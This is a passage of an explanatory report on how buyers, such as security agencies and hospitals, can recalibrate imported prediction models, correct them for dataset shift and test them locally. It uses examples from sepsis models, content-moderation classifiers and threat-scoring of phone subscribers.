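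BSR also concluded that the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Its training data contained less Palestinian Arabic and came from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom didn't understand the dialect. BSR found no intentional bias, but it found unintentional effects on Palestinians' freedom of expression. It couldn't attribute all the difference in flagging to error, because the amount of violating content may also have differed between the languages.

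Concept shift can arise here from a single word. *Shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", can praise someone who carried out an attack, but Arabic speakers also use it for civilians who die in wars or accidents. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported that the word accounted for more removals on Meta's platforms than any other single word or phrase. A classifier that learned the word from posts praising attackers would also flag posts by grieving relatives, which would be more common during a war.

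Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier, but it then applied different thresholds to different regions. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid comments when its system was 80 percent certain that they were hostile, but had lowered this to 25 percent for the Palestinian territories. If those percentages were well calibrated, about three in four comments just above the new threshold would not have been hostile. Meta was responding to a surge of hateful comments, and the lower threshold would also have caught more of them.

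### Large language models on the same tasks

Large language models, like those behind chatbots, are trained on text in many languages and don't need separate training for each one, which could reduce the problem. In 2025, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser tested several on hate speech in eight languages other than English. Smaller models trained on local examples usually did better on real posts, but the large language models did better on sentences constructed to test specific abilities, such as telling a slur from a quotation that condemns it. A buyer who tested a large language model only on such sentences would overestimate how well it handles real posts.

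The choice of model also affects who gets flagged. In 2025, Fasching and Lelkes gave seven moderation systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the systems often rated identical sentences very differently. An agency that switched suppliers could therefore flag different citizens as hostile, even if its policy stayed the same.

Rare events also remain hard to detect. In work published in 2025, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues labeled a random sample of one day's Twitter posts in eight languages. Publicly available hate speech detectors performed far worse on these posts than on academic datasets, especially in non-European languages. Academic datasets are designed to contain a high share of hateful posts. Hate was rare in the random sample, and the detectors confused it with ordinary rudeness.

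The 2025 results for deception are worse. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger had people write arguments in German and English that either matched or contradicted their own beliefs. Language models and older classifiers performed near chance on these texts, though some did well on established datasets. The researchers suspect that earlier successes came largely from how each dataset was collected, just as the malware detectors described earlier learned the peculiarities of a sandbox. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies and may understand dialects better, but they still can't detect deceit in a text that contains no sign of it.

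### What a face test can tell a buyer about intent

A product that identifies people and then scores their intent cannot be more reliable than its identifications. Suppose 90 percent of its face matches are correct, and 40 percent of the people it flags as threats would be threats if every match were correct. If the two kinds of error are independent, only about 36 percent of its flags lead the police to a correctly identified person who is a threat. A buyer can measure the face-matching errors by testing the product on volunteers before signing a contract.

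Such a test also shows whether the seller chose its threshold for a population like the buyer's. If the false match rate among local women is 50 times the advertised rate, the seller either didn't test on similar people or didn't disclose the results. Either is a reason to distrust its claims about intent, which are harder to check.

Even perfect face recognition results would show only that police can identify the people they stop, not that software can read those people's intent. Essex could test face recognition by hiring 188 actors to walk past a camera because an actor's face works as well for the test as a wanted man's. Intent is harder to test because no one can hire actors to really intend an attack, and the fear of a volunteer playing a smuggler may look nothing like a real smuggler's.

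## Can a model be corrected for its new population?

A buyer can repair an imported model that performs badly instead of discarding it. The repairs range from changing one number to building a new model. The simplest ones change how the buyer interprets the scores but not how the model ranks people. If the signs the model uses mean something different in the new population, the ranking itself is wrong, and correcting it requires labels from that population.

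| Correction | What it can repair | Local data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Too many or too few flags | Unlabeled scores |
| Base-rate correction | A change in how common the trait is | An estimate of the local base rate |
| Refitting intercept and slope | Probabilities that are too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate | Dozens to thousands of labels |
| Reweighting source data | Covariate shift | Unlabeled records |
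| Retraining with some local data | Covariate shift and some concept shift | Often hundreds or thousands of labels |
| Building a new model | Any shift that local data can reveal | A full set of local labels |

The way a model is exported limits which corrections the buyer can make. A buyer who receives only probabilities from a hosted service can still recalibrate the probabilities or move the threshold. Reweighting also requires the seller's training records.

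### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model's scores for members and non-members of an armed group follow bell curves with the same spread, and members score 2.5 standard deviations higher on average. The target country has 100 members among 100,000 subscribers.

| False-alarm rate at the threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 57 | 999 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 28 | 100 | 22% |

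Raising the threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the agency finds half as many members. If the agency only wants a manageable number of files, it can choose a threshold without any labels, for example by opening the 500 files with the highest scores. But it can't tell from the scores alone how many of those 500 people are members.

Changing the threshold does not help if members no longer score higher than other people. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, precision equals the base rate of 0.1 percent at every threshold.

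### Correcting for a new base rate

When a trait is rarer in the target population, the model's probabilities are too high. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected odds = original odds × (target base-rate odds / source base-rate odds)

For example, a model from a population where 20 percent of people have the trait might assign someone a 60 percent risk, or odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The base-rate odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in that population and 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204 in a target population where 2 percent have the trait. The correction multiplies the person's odds by the ratio of the target base-rate odds to the source base-rate odds, which is about 0.082. The corrected odds are about 0.122, or a risk of about 11 percent.

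| Original risk (base rate 20%) | Corrected risk (base rate 2%) |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 42% |
| 60% | 11% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. A cutoff of 50 percent on the corrected scale flags the same people as a cutoff of about 92 percent on the original scale.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains that the formula assumes people with the trait behave as they did in the source population, and that people without it do too. Suppose the 60 percent risk belongs to someone who changes SIM cards often and the 10 percent risk to someone who doesn't. If members in the target country keep their cards to avoid a fingerprint check, the second person may be more likely to be a member, but the correction still puts the first person at 11 percent and the second at 0.9 percent.

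The source base rate in the formula is the share of members in the training data, which may differ greatly from their share of the source country's population. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) points out that developers often over-represent a rare class to balance their data. If half of the training examples were members, the same 60 percent score would mean a risk of only 3 percent in the target population. A buyer who doesn't know how the seller assembled the training data can't apply the formula.

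The target base rate is also uncertain for a clandestine group. If the agency estimates 2 percent and the true rate is 0.2 percent, the person in the example has a risk of about 1 percent, not 11 percent. Some methods estimate the base rate from unlabeled scores, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that many classifiers are overconfident and need calibrating first.

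### Refitting the intercept and slope

With some local labels, the buyer can estimate the correction from outcomes. Standard recalibration fits two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b:

log(corrected odds) = a + b × log(original odds)

The intercept a raises or lowers every estimate. With b fixed at 1, it multiplies all the odds by the same number, as the base-rate correction does. A slope b below 1 pulls extreme estimates toward the middle. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a 90 percent risk becomes 75 percent and a 10 percent risk becomes 25 percent. The ranking doesn't change as long as b is positive.

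A few dozen labels can be enough to correct a model when the outcome is fairly common. *MedJev* (2026) recalibrated a medical model's predictions of death in hospital. With 50 labeled examples, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 29 percentage points to about 3, while the AUC stayed the same.

Ma, Jia and Zhang compared recalibration with more extensive updates in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026). They built a score from 14 survey answers given by American high school students in 2015 to identify those who reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then applied it to four later surveys. The score's AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but it overestimated risk in three of the four surveys.

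A base-rate correction would have made two of those three errors worse. Reported attempts were slightly more common in 2019 and 2023 than in 2015, so the formula would have raised estimates that were already too high. A larger share of students had high scores, but the same answers indicated a lower risk than before.

With 1,000 new labels, adjusting the intercept alone left the score well calibrated in 76 to 88 percent of runs, depending on the survey. Refitting all the weights did so in 22 to 70 percent. With 250 labels, refitting also reduced the AUC by about 0.04, because a sample that size typically included only 19 to 27 students who had reported an attempt.

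Finding enough positive cases is much harder for a threat model. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, an agency would have to establish the true status of about 20,000 randomly chosen people to find 20 members. It could choose high-scoring people more often and adjust for that afterward, but only if it recorded each person's chance of selection.

These results also come from a favorable case. The students were all in one country, and the score's slope stayed within 2 percent of its ideal value of 1. The slope of a breast cancer model tested in eight countries varied much more. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, that model's slope in another country could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.58. When individual signs have different effects in the new population, no single intercept and slope will correct them all.

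Recalibration can also hide the reason for an error. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk partly because researchers and clinicians recorded family history differently. Researchers had recorded almost any relative's cancer, while clinicians tended to note only serious cases, so a note in a clinical file indicated a higher risk than one in a research file. Police files may differ in the same way if one force logs every contact with a suspect and another logs only those that seem important. Swaminathan and colleagues recommend finding the cause before changing the model. For example, if the second force is about to adopt the first one's recording rules, recalibrating to its old files would create a new error.

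### Reweighting the source data

Importance weighting retrains the model on the source data, but gives more influence to people who resemble the target population. Each person's weight is

weight = frequency of such records in the target / frequency in the source

Under covariate shift, this makes the source data resemble a sample from the target population without any local labels. Suppose the seller has 10,000 labeled subscribers of three kinds:

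| Kind of subscriber | Source share | Target share | Weight | Labeled source examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Settled | 79.9% | 20% | 0.25 | 7,990 |
| Border traders | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| Mobile-money agents | 0.1% | 30% | 300 | 10 |

The weights for settled people and traders are reasonable. But the ten mobile-money agents now supply 30 percent of the weighted data, and a mistaken label for one of them counts as 300 mistakes. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 110, so for many purposes the 10,000 labels are no more informative than 110 labels from the target population.

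If the source data contained no mobile-money agents, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure dataset that includes only men, which no weighting can make representative of women.

The developer can limit extreme weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, a method that *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) examines. Taking the square root reduces the agents' weight from 300 to about 17 and raises the effective sample size to about 5,400. But the agents then make up only 2 percent of the weighted data, compared with 30 percent of the target population, so most of the shift that affects them remains uncorrected.

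According to *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), extreme weights are common when a model has many features, because few people in the source data closely resemble any given person in the target data. Models built on phone data can have about a thousand features.

Weighting may not help even when the populations overlap well. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict who smoked among participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested them on people of different ages. Weighting improved a simple linear model but worsened gradient boosting, the method behind the Togo phone model. Gradient boosting was already flexible enough to learn different patterns for young and old people, so the weights only made its estimates noisier.

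Importance weighting can't repair concept shift, because every label still comes from the source population. For example, if traders in the target country behave differently, reweighting data from a thousand source traders won't reveal it.

### Retraining with some local data

If the relation between behavior and the trait has changed, a model needs local labels to learn the new one. The developer can start from the imported model and adjust it with the local data. In a model made of decision trees, for example, the developer can keep each tree's splits and update only the values at the ends of its branches. If a branch's value is 0.8 in the source model and 0.2 when estimated from the local data, a weighted average that gives the source value 60 percent of the weight is 0.56. Branches that no one in the local data reaches keep their old values.

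Another approach is to make the original model resistant to shift, so that it needs less adjustment. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 training methods in 2023 and found that none consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. The methods designed for robustness narrowed the performance gap between source and target mainly by doing worse on the source.

A later comparison had more success. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of about 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Their method, anchor regression, trains on several hospital databases at once and minimizes

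sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over databases of [patient records × (average error)²]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary training. A larger γ penalizes a model that overestimates in one database and underestimates in another, even if the errors cancel overall. The penalty is meant to favor relations that hold everywhere. A drug that raises blood pressure does so in every hospital, but the link between receiving it and dying depends on which patients doctors give it to.

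In predicting a measure of kidney function, the tree-based version reduced the error by about 1 percent in four of the databases and 3 percent in the most dissimilar one, a Chinese children's hospital. Choosing γ was difficult because the values that tested best on the source databases were too low for the hospitals that differed most.

Londschien and colleagues also calculated how many local patients a new model would need to match the imported one:

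| Target | Local patients that matched the imported model |
|---|---:|
| Most of the main US and European databases | About 1,500–15,000 |
| Chinese children's hospital, two blood measurements | About 100 |

At the children's hospital, a model trained on about 100 local children did as well on these two tasks as one trained with the shift-resistant method on more than 100,000 American and European patients, most of them adults. So local data helped far more than a better training method where the shift was largest. In most of the main databases, refitting the imported model worked best with moderate amounts of local data, and the outside data added nothing once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available.

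A sample of 100 people would be less useful for correcting a threat model than for correcting a model based on blood tests. A blood test gives a precise number for each patient, often several times, but a random sample of 100 subscribers would probably include no members of a rare group.

The estimated gain is smaller for yes-or-no outcomes in census data. Zeng and colleagues moved models of public health insurance coverage between US states and tuned them on 32 labels from the new state. Performance rose by an average of 1.2 points, and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest cases, where the relation between features and outcome had changed most. Public insurance is common, so a sample of 32 people can include many who have it.

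Tuning a model on too little local data can make it worse. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), researchers adapted a model from hospital ultrasound machines to a cheap handheld probe. Tuning it on two local images made it significantly worse. Accuracy improved steadily from four images upward, but no amount of tuning they tried was significantly better than using the original model.

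### Building a new model

A buyer who builds a new model can choose features that are informative in the new country and define the label for their own purpose. A new model is sometimes the only way to deal with concept shift. Cai and colleagues suggest looking for additional features that make the relation between features and outcome stable again, such as border crossings in the earlier SIM-card example.

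Correcting a model mainly requires labeled data from the new population. A reasonable local wealth model needed one or two thousand survey answers, and the gains from personalizing the students' mood models depended on each student's own reports. A new model trained on few positive cases is likely to rely on coincidental patterns instead of real signs of membership. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, repeatedly refitting a whole model never did better than recalibrating it and often needed much more data.

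### Local labels that repeat the agency's mistakes

A security agency usually gets its local labels from its own analysts, informers and detentions. Retraining on these labels teaches the model to imitate the judgments behind them, even though the agency may have bought the model because it doubted those judgments.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 subscribers, 10,000 change SIM cards often. One percent of both the frequent changers and the other subscribers belong to an armed group, so changing cards often does not predict membership. But the police consider it suspicious, so they investigate half of the frequent changers and only 5 percent of the others. They correctly identify every member they investigate.

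| | Frequent changers | Everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subscribers | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| True members | 100 | 900 |
| People investigated | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Members found | 50 | 45 |
| Share of all subscribers labeled "member" | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the agency treats everyone without a member label as a non-member, a retrained model will rate frequent changers as ten times as likely as other people to belong to the group. A test against the same labels will seem to confirm this. Flagging all frequent changers catches 50 of the 95 labeled members, or 53 percent, but only 100 of the 1,000 true members, or 10 percent, which is no better than flagging 10,000 people at random.

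In this case, the agency could avoid the error by training only on people it had investigated, including those it cleared. Among them, 1 percent of each group are members. This works because the police chose people by a behavior that appears in the records. According to earlier theory summarized in *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026), weighting can correct a sample if selection depended only on the recorded features, but if selection also depended on the outcome, the biased sample alone doesn't contain enough information to correct it.

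Whether the police investigate someone often depends on whether that person is a member. Officers act on tips, and an informer may know some members personally. People the police investigate after a tip are then more likely to be members than others with identical phone records. If the tips aren't in the data, the agency can't work out how much more likely they are.

Mistaken findings are even harder to correct. Suppose officers treat card changing as evidence during an investigation, and wrongly label 10 percent of innocent frequent changers as members but 1 percent of other innocent people. Among those investigated, 11 percent of frequent changers and 2 percent of the others would be labeled members. Investigating ten times as many people would produce the same percentages and make them seem more certain.

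The ultrasound study, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, measured this kind of limit. The model was already within 9.5 millimeters, on average, of the local tracings that researchers used for tuning, but those tracings differed from the hospital's measurements by 10.4 millimeters. A model that reproduced the tracings perfectly would have kept all of their error. The researchers could see this because they had the hospital's measurements for comparison, but an agency may have no second record of who belongs to an armed group.

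Simpler corrections can depend on the same judgment. An agency that overestimates the group's size will put too high a base rate into the formula. One that recalibrates to arrests will get good estimates of the chance of arrest, much as OxRec's English version came to predict police suspicion as well as conviction.

Lenders can avoid a similar circularity by approving, at random, a few applicants they would otherwise reject. An agency would have to investigate people at random, regardless of their scores, and have someone who doesn't know the scores or the phone records decide who is a member. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 such investigations would find about ten members and intrude on about 9,990 other people.

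## What tests should a buyer run before relying on an imported model?

Hospitals often buy prediction models that a software company built on other hospitals' patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 independent studies of such models from Epic, the maker of the sepsis model described earlier. Epic's index of patients' risk of deteriorating had an average AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But its end-of-life index averaged 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's tests, and its first sepsis model averaged 0.65, compared with 0.76 to 0.83. Hospitals could not have known from Epic's figures which models would stay accurate.

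A buyer of a threat model can follow much the same protocol as a careful hospital. The order of the steps matters because someone who has seen the results can usually find a definition or threshold that makes them look better.

### Preparing the test

The buyer first writes down what the model is supposed to do and what will happen to the people it flags. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical models, also starts with who will receive the output, what action will follow and how staff will manage errors. The buyer's description has to be specific enough to test, which "finds terrorists" is not. For example, the buyer could write that, among adult customers of the two largest phone operators, the model flags at least 70 percent of those who worked for the group in the past year, and that at least half the people it flags did so.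 The buyer would add that an analyst will spend two hours on the file of each person flagged.

The next test is an audit of the labels. The buyer asks the seller who decided that each person was a member, on what evidence and under which definition, and then has its own staff re-judge a random sample of the source files. The definition alone can change the results substantially. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits against three standard definitions of sepsis. The patients and scores were the same each time, but the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

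When a trait is rare, even a small labeling error rate can make most of the positive labels wrong. Suppose 0.1 percent of people belong to a group, and the labels mark all of them as members but also 0.5 percent of everyone else. Five of every six people labeled as members then do not belong to the group. Dutta and colleagues checked their labels against 35 randomly chosen patient records. Even if all 35 were right, up to about 8 percent of the labels could have been wrong, so a check of that size would be far too small for a threat model.

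The buyer then compares the source and target records feature by feature, including missing values, units and file formats. Even without labels, the buyer can use these records to find technical faults and to identify local groups that are rare in the source data, which can then be sampled more heavily. The buyer can't tell from unlabeled records whether the model still works.

After that, the buyer freezes the model's version, its threshold, the software that prepares the records and the rules for filling gaps. If the seller changes any of these during the test, the results will come from a mixture of two products. The buyer can check whether the installed software calculates scores correctly by running a few dozen invented cases and comparing the results with scores worked out independently using the published formula. This check would probably have exposed the swapped OxRec formulas in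 the Dutch probation service before staff used them.

### Choosing people and establishing the truth

The test sample should be a random draw from everyone the model will score. A sample from the capital, or from one operator's customers, tests the model on a different population. A random draw contains few members of a rare group, so the buyer usually has to add a separate set of known members to measure how often the model detects them.

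Those known members are unlikely to be typical. Courts and informers may know mostly about commanders, or about people who were careless with their phones, whom the model may find more easily than other members. The buyer should record how each member was identified and leave out of the test anyone found through the behavior the model looks for, since a rule about changing SIM cards will detect people whom the police arrested for changing SIM cards.

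The investigators who decide who is a member should not see the model's scores or the phone features used to compute them. Two investigators should judge each case separately, and a third should settle disagreements. Some cases will stay unresolved, so the buyer should report the results twice, once counting those people as members and once counting them as innocent.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the frozen model runs on live local data while nobody acts on its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one at a children's hospital in Toronto in *The silent trial*. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded its predictions for new patients without showing them to the doctors. On these patients,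 the model's AUC was 0.50, and it flagged all 523 kidneys.

Most of the problem came from the file format, though the researchers first suspected differences between the patients. The new infants were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

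That improvement could have been partly luck, because the team found the fix using the same 523 kidneys. So they retrained the model with those images included and ran a second silent trial on 711 new ones, where the AUC was 0.91. The model detected 97 percent of the kidneys that needed surgery, but it also flagged 46 percent of the others. A buyer who repairs a model after a failed trial has to test the repaired version on new people.

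A silent trial shows little about a model's accuracy unless someone establishes the true outcomes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Far fewer of them reported checking the model's output against the truth at the local site than reported standard performance measures. There were no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. Without outcomes, a trial can still measure missing data, delays and the number of alerts, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists these among the purposes of a silent trial.

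If officers acted on flags during the trial, they would collect more evidence about flagged people than about others, and the trial could no longer measure the model fairly. Security agencies may object that a person whose flag is sealed could be planning an attack, but until the trial ends, nobody knows whether flagged people are more likely than others to be doing so. Their ordinary investigations continue during the trial, as the Toronto doctors' care did.

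### A worked example

Suppose the agency tests the model on 30 local people who belong to the group and 3,000 who don't. The model flags 27 of the 30 and none of the 3,000. A seller could describe this as 90 percent detection and perfect precision.

The true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. If it is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n people is

(1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−nf)

This chance is 5 percent when nf is about 3, so after a clean test the agency can be 95 percent confident that f is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a test of 3,000 people, the limit is 0.1 percent.

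The detection rate is also uncertain, because 30 members are few. A standard 95 percent interval for 27 out of 30 (the Wilson interval) runs from about 74 to 97 percent. If 0.1 percent of the population belongs to the group, the lowest precision consistent with both limits is

(0.74 × 0.001) / (0.74 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.43

| | Seen in the test | Unfavorable limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection rate | 90% | 74% |
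| False-alarm rate | 0% | 0.1% |
| Precision at a 0.1% base rate | 100% | 43% |

In a country with a million subscribers, the unfavorable limits mean that the agency would find 740 of 1,000 members and flag 999 innocent people, a precision of 43 percent. The true precision may be much higher, but the test results don't establish that. Precision also depends on the base rate, and if only 0.02 percent of people belong to the group, the same limits give a precision of 13 percent.

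Testing more non-members would raise the guaranteed precision more than testing more members would. Testing 60 members, with the same 90 percent detection, would raise it only to about 44 percent, while testing 6,000 non-members with no false alarms would raise it to 60 percent. The next table shows how many non-members the agency would have to test, with no false alarms, to guarantee various levels of precision, assuming 74 percent detection and a base rate of 0.1 percent.

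| Guaranteed precision | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Non-members needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.074% | 4,050 |
| 80% | 0.0185% | 16,200 |
| 90% | 0.008% | 37,500 |

The last row has the same false-alarm rate as the best result in the SKYNET slides. The NSA had enough phones to estimate a rate that low, but it had only seven couriers for estimating the detection rate.

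These are minimum sizes, and a good model will often fail a minimum-sized test. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 0.03 percent has only a 41 percent chance of producing no false alarms among 3,000 people. An agency that tests 10,000 people can allow up to four false alarms and still be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The same model would pass that test about 82 percent of the time.

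### When the usual sample sizes are too small

The rule of three also assumes that each person is an independent test. In the National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test, one woman apparently accounted for most of the false alarms at Essex's threshold, and testing her on more walks would not have shown how the software treats other people. People who share a village, an employer or a family handset can produce similar errors too. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops sample-size calculations for such clustered data. A common approximation divides the number of people by

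1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of people per cluster and r is the correlation between their results. If the 3,000 non-members came from 100 villages of 30 people, with a correlation of 0.05, they would be worth only about 1,220 independent people. The limit on the false-alarm rate would then be about 0.25 percent instead of 0.1.

Measuring calibration takes more members than the worked example has. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 people with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a random sample would need about 100,000 people to include 100 members.

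Even 100 may be too few. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculate the sample size for each test from the model's expected performance and the precision the tester wants. Their example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, an outcome that 43 percent of patients had. Estimating the AUC precisely enough would take 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope would take 949, of whom 408 would be expected to deteriorate.

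In simulated tests of 100 patients, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent ranged from about 60 to 100 percent, even though the model's probabilities were exactly right. A buyer with so few cases could reject a well-calibrated model or accept a poorly calibrated one by chance. A buyer that can't measure calibration shouldn't treat the model's scores as probabilities, although it may still be able to test a single threshold.

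### One sepsis model in four health systems

In Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Each system had first tuned the model to its own past patients. To compare them, the researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model detected 60 percent of sepsis cases:

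| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version was better than the first in every system. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60 percent of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. All four systems are in the same country and use the same records software, so a buyer abroad has even less reason to rely on a threshold or precision figure from elsewhere.

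The 60 percent also leaves out some patients. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. At Michigan, these were 30 percent of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42 percent of all cases. A phone-based threat model would have a similar gap if it gave no score to people who rarely use a phone, and its detection rate should include them.

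Doctors saw the alerts, so this wasn't a silent trial. The alerts could have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They note that the effect may have been small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived and it replaced an older alert system. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores in their own evaluation.

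### Reporting results and applying limits

A test report should give the detection rate, false-alarm rate, precision and calibration, each with an uncertainty interval and the number of people it is based on. It should also state what counts as one case. In the four health systems, precision was 13 to 26 percent when the researchers counted each hospital visit once, but 2 to 4 percent when they counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours.

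The same choice affects a threat model that scores everyone again each week. If it flags 0.1 percent of innocent people each week, and the errors are independent from week to week, it will flag about 5 percent of them at least once within a year. If it flags the same people every week, the yearly figure stays near 0.1 percent. A test that scores each person only once won't show which case applies.

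Each subgroup needs its own sample. A minority that makes up 5 percent of the population would supply about 150 of 3,000 randomly chosen people. If there were no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 2 percent for the minority, compared with 0.1 percent for the whole sample. To reach 0.1 percent for the minority, the agency would need to test 3,000 people from that group.

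Biometrics has an international standard for comparing performance across groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024). It requires testers to prepare a plan that states the groups, the size of difference that matters and the reasons for the sample size. It also advises against guessing someone's group from the same photo that the software compares, since a distorted photo could affect both the guess and the comparison. By the same logic, a tester shouldn't guess people's ethnicity from the calls and locations that a threat model scores.

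The standard covers biometric recognition and excludes software that estimates emotions, so a seller of intent-detection software can't claim to meet it. ISO/IEC now list it for revision. It leaves regulators or buyers to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Differences and ratios can give very different impressions. If the false-alarm rate is 0.05 percent in one group and 0.5 percent in another, the difference is less than half a percentage point, but innocent people in the second group are ten times as likely to be flagged.

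The buyer therefore has to set its own limits, and should do so before anyone sees the results. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) points out that the AUC doesn't account for the decision the model is for, so a limit on the AUC alone isn't enough. In the worked example, the agency had decided that at least half the flagged people should be members. The observed precision was 100 percent, but the test guaranteed only 43 percent, so the model doesn't pass. The agency can test about 1,000 more non-members or decline the model, but it shouldn't lower the limit to 40 percent just because the result came close.

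This rule will reject some good models for lack of data. Under the opposite rule, accepting a model unless a test proves it bad, a model would pass most easily when the test was smallest, because an agency that tested ten people would almost never find a problem.

Test results also go out of date. The Togo model became noticeably less accurate within about 18 months, although Dutta and colleagues found no decline in a study lasting less than six months. An agency might repeat the test every year, and also whenever the seller updates the model, an operator changes its prices or a conflict displaces many people. Later tests still need a random sample of people who were never flagged, and investigators who can't see the scores, or the agency will mostly learn about people it already suspected.

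### Evidence that should not replace a local test

Sellers may instead offer a high overall accuracy, which can hide poor accuracy among the people who are hard to classify. Under one of the definitions that Dutta and colleagues used, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.85 overall. But about two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home the same day, almost none of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.69. Similarly, a threat model may look good because it easily clears pensioners who make two calls a week, even though it fails to distinguish couriers from truck drivers.

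Tests on balanced samples exaggerate precision. Suppose a seller tests its model on 500 members and 500 other people, and the model detects 90 percent of the members and falsely flags 5 percent of the others. Precision is about 95 percent in that test, but less than 2 percent at the same error rates in a population where 0.1 percent are members. Some sellers may quote an F1 score, which combines precision and detection into one number. In this example it would fall from 0.92 to 0.03. Van Calster and colleagues criticize the F1 score because it is hard to interpret and ignores the people a model correctly clears.

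Agreement between raters doesn't show that a form predicts anything, as the Australian study of extremists illustrated. For example, two analysts who learned the same mistaken idea about tattoos would give almost identical ratings.

Customer references can mislead even when every customer is honest. According to NCJA, an American criminal justice association, SoundThinking has claimed 97 percent accuracy from 2019 to 2021 for ShotSpotter, its microphone network that alerts police to gunfire, and says the figure comes from police reports. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Questions, Myths and Facts* puts the false-positive rate at 0.5 percent and mentions more than 160 client cities. It adds that an outside analytics firm verified the figures.

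Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) object that the company learns only about the errors that police report. They note that Chicago police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts (91 percent) in 2020 and the first half of 2021. A University of Michigan summary (2026) cites a similar figure, 89 percent, from a separate study. Some of these alerts may have been correct, because someone can fire a gun and leave before police arrive. But officers often couldn't know whether an alert was right, and an officer who finds an empty street may not report an error, so an audit of the reports can miss errors.

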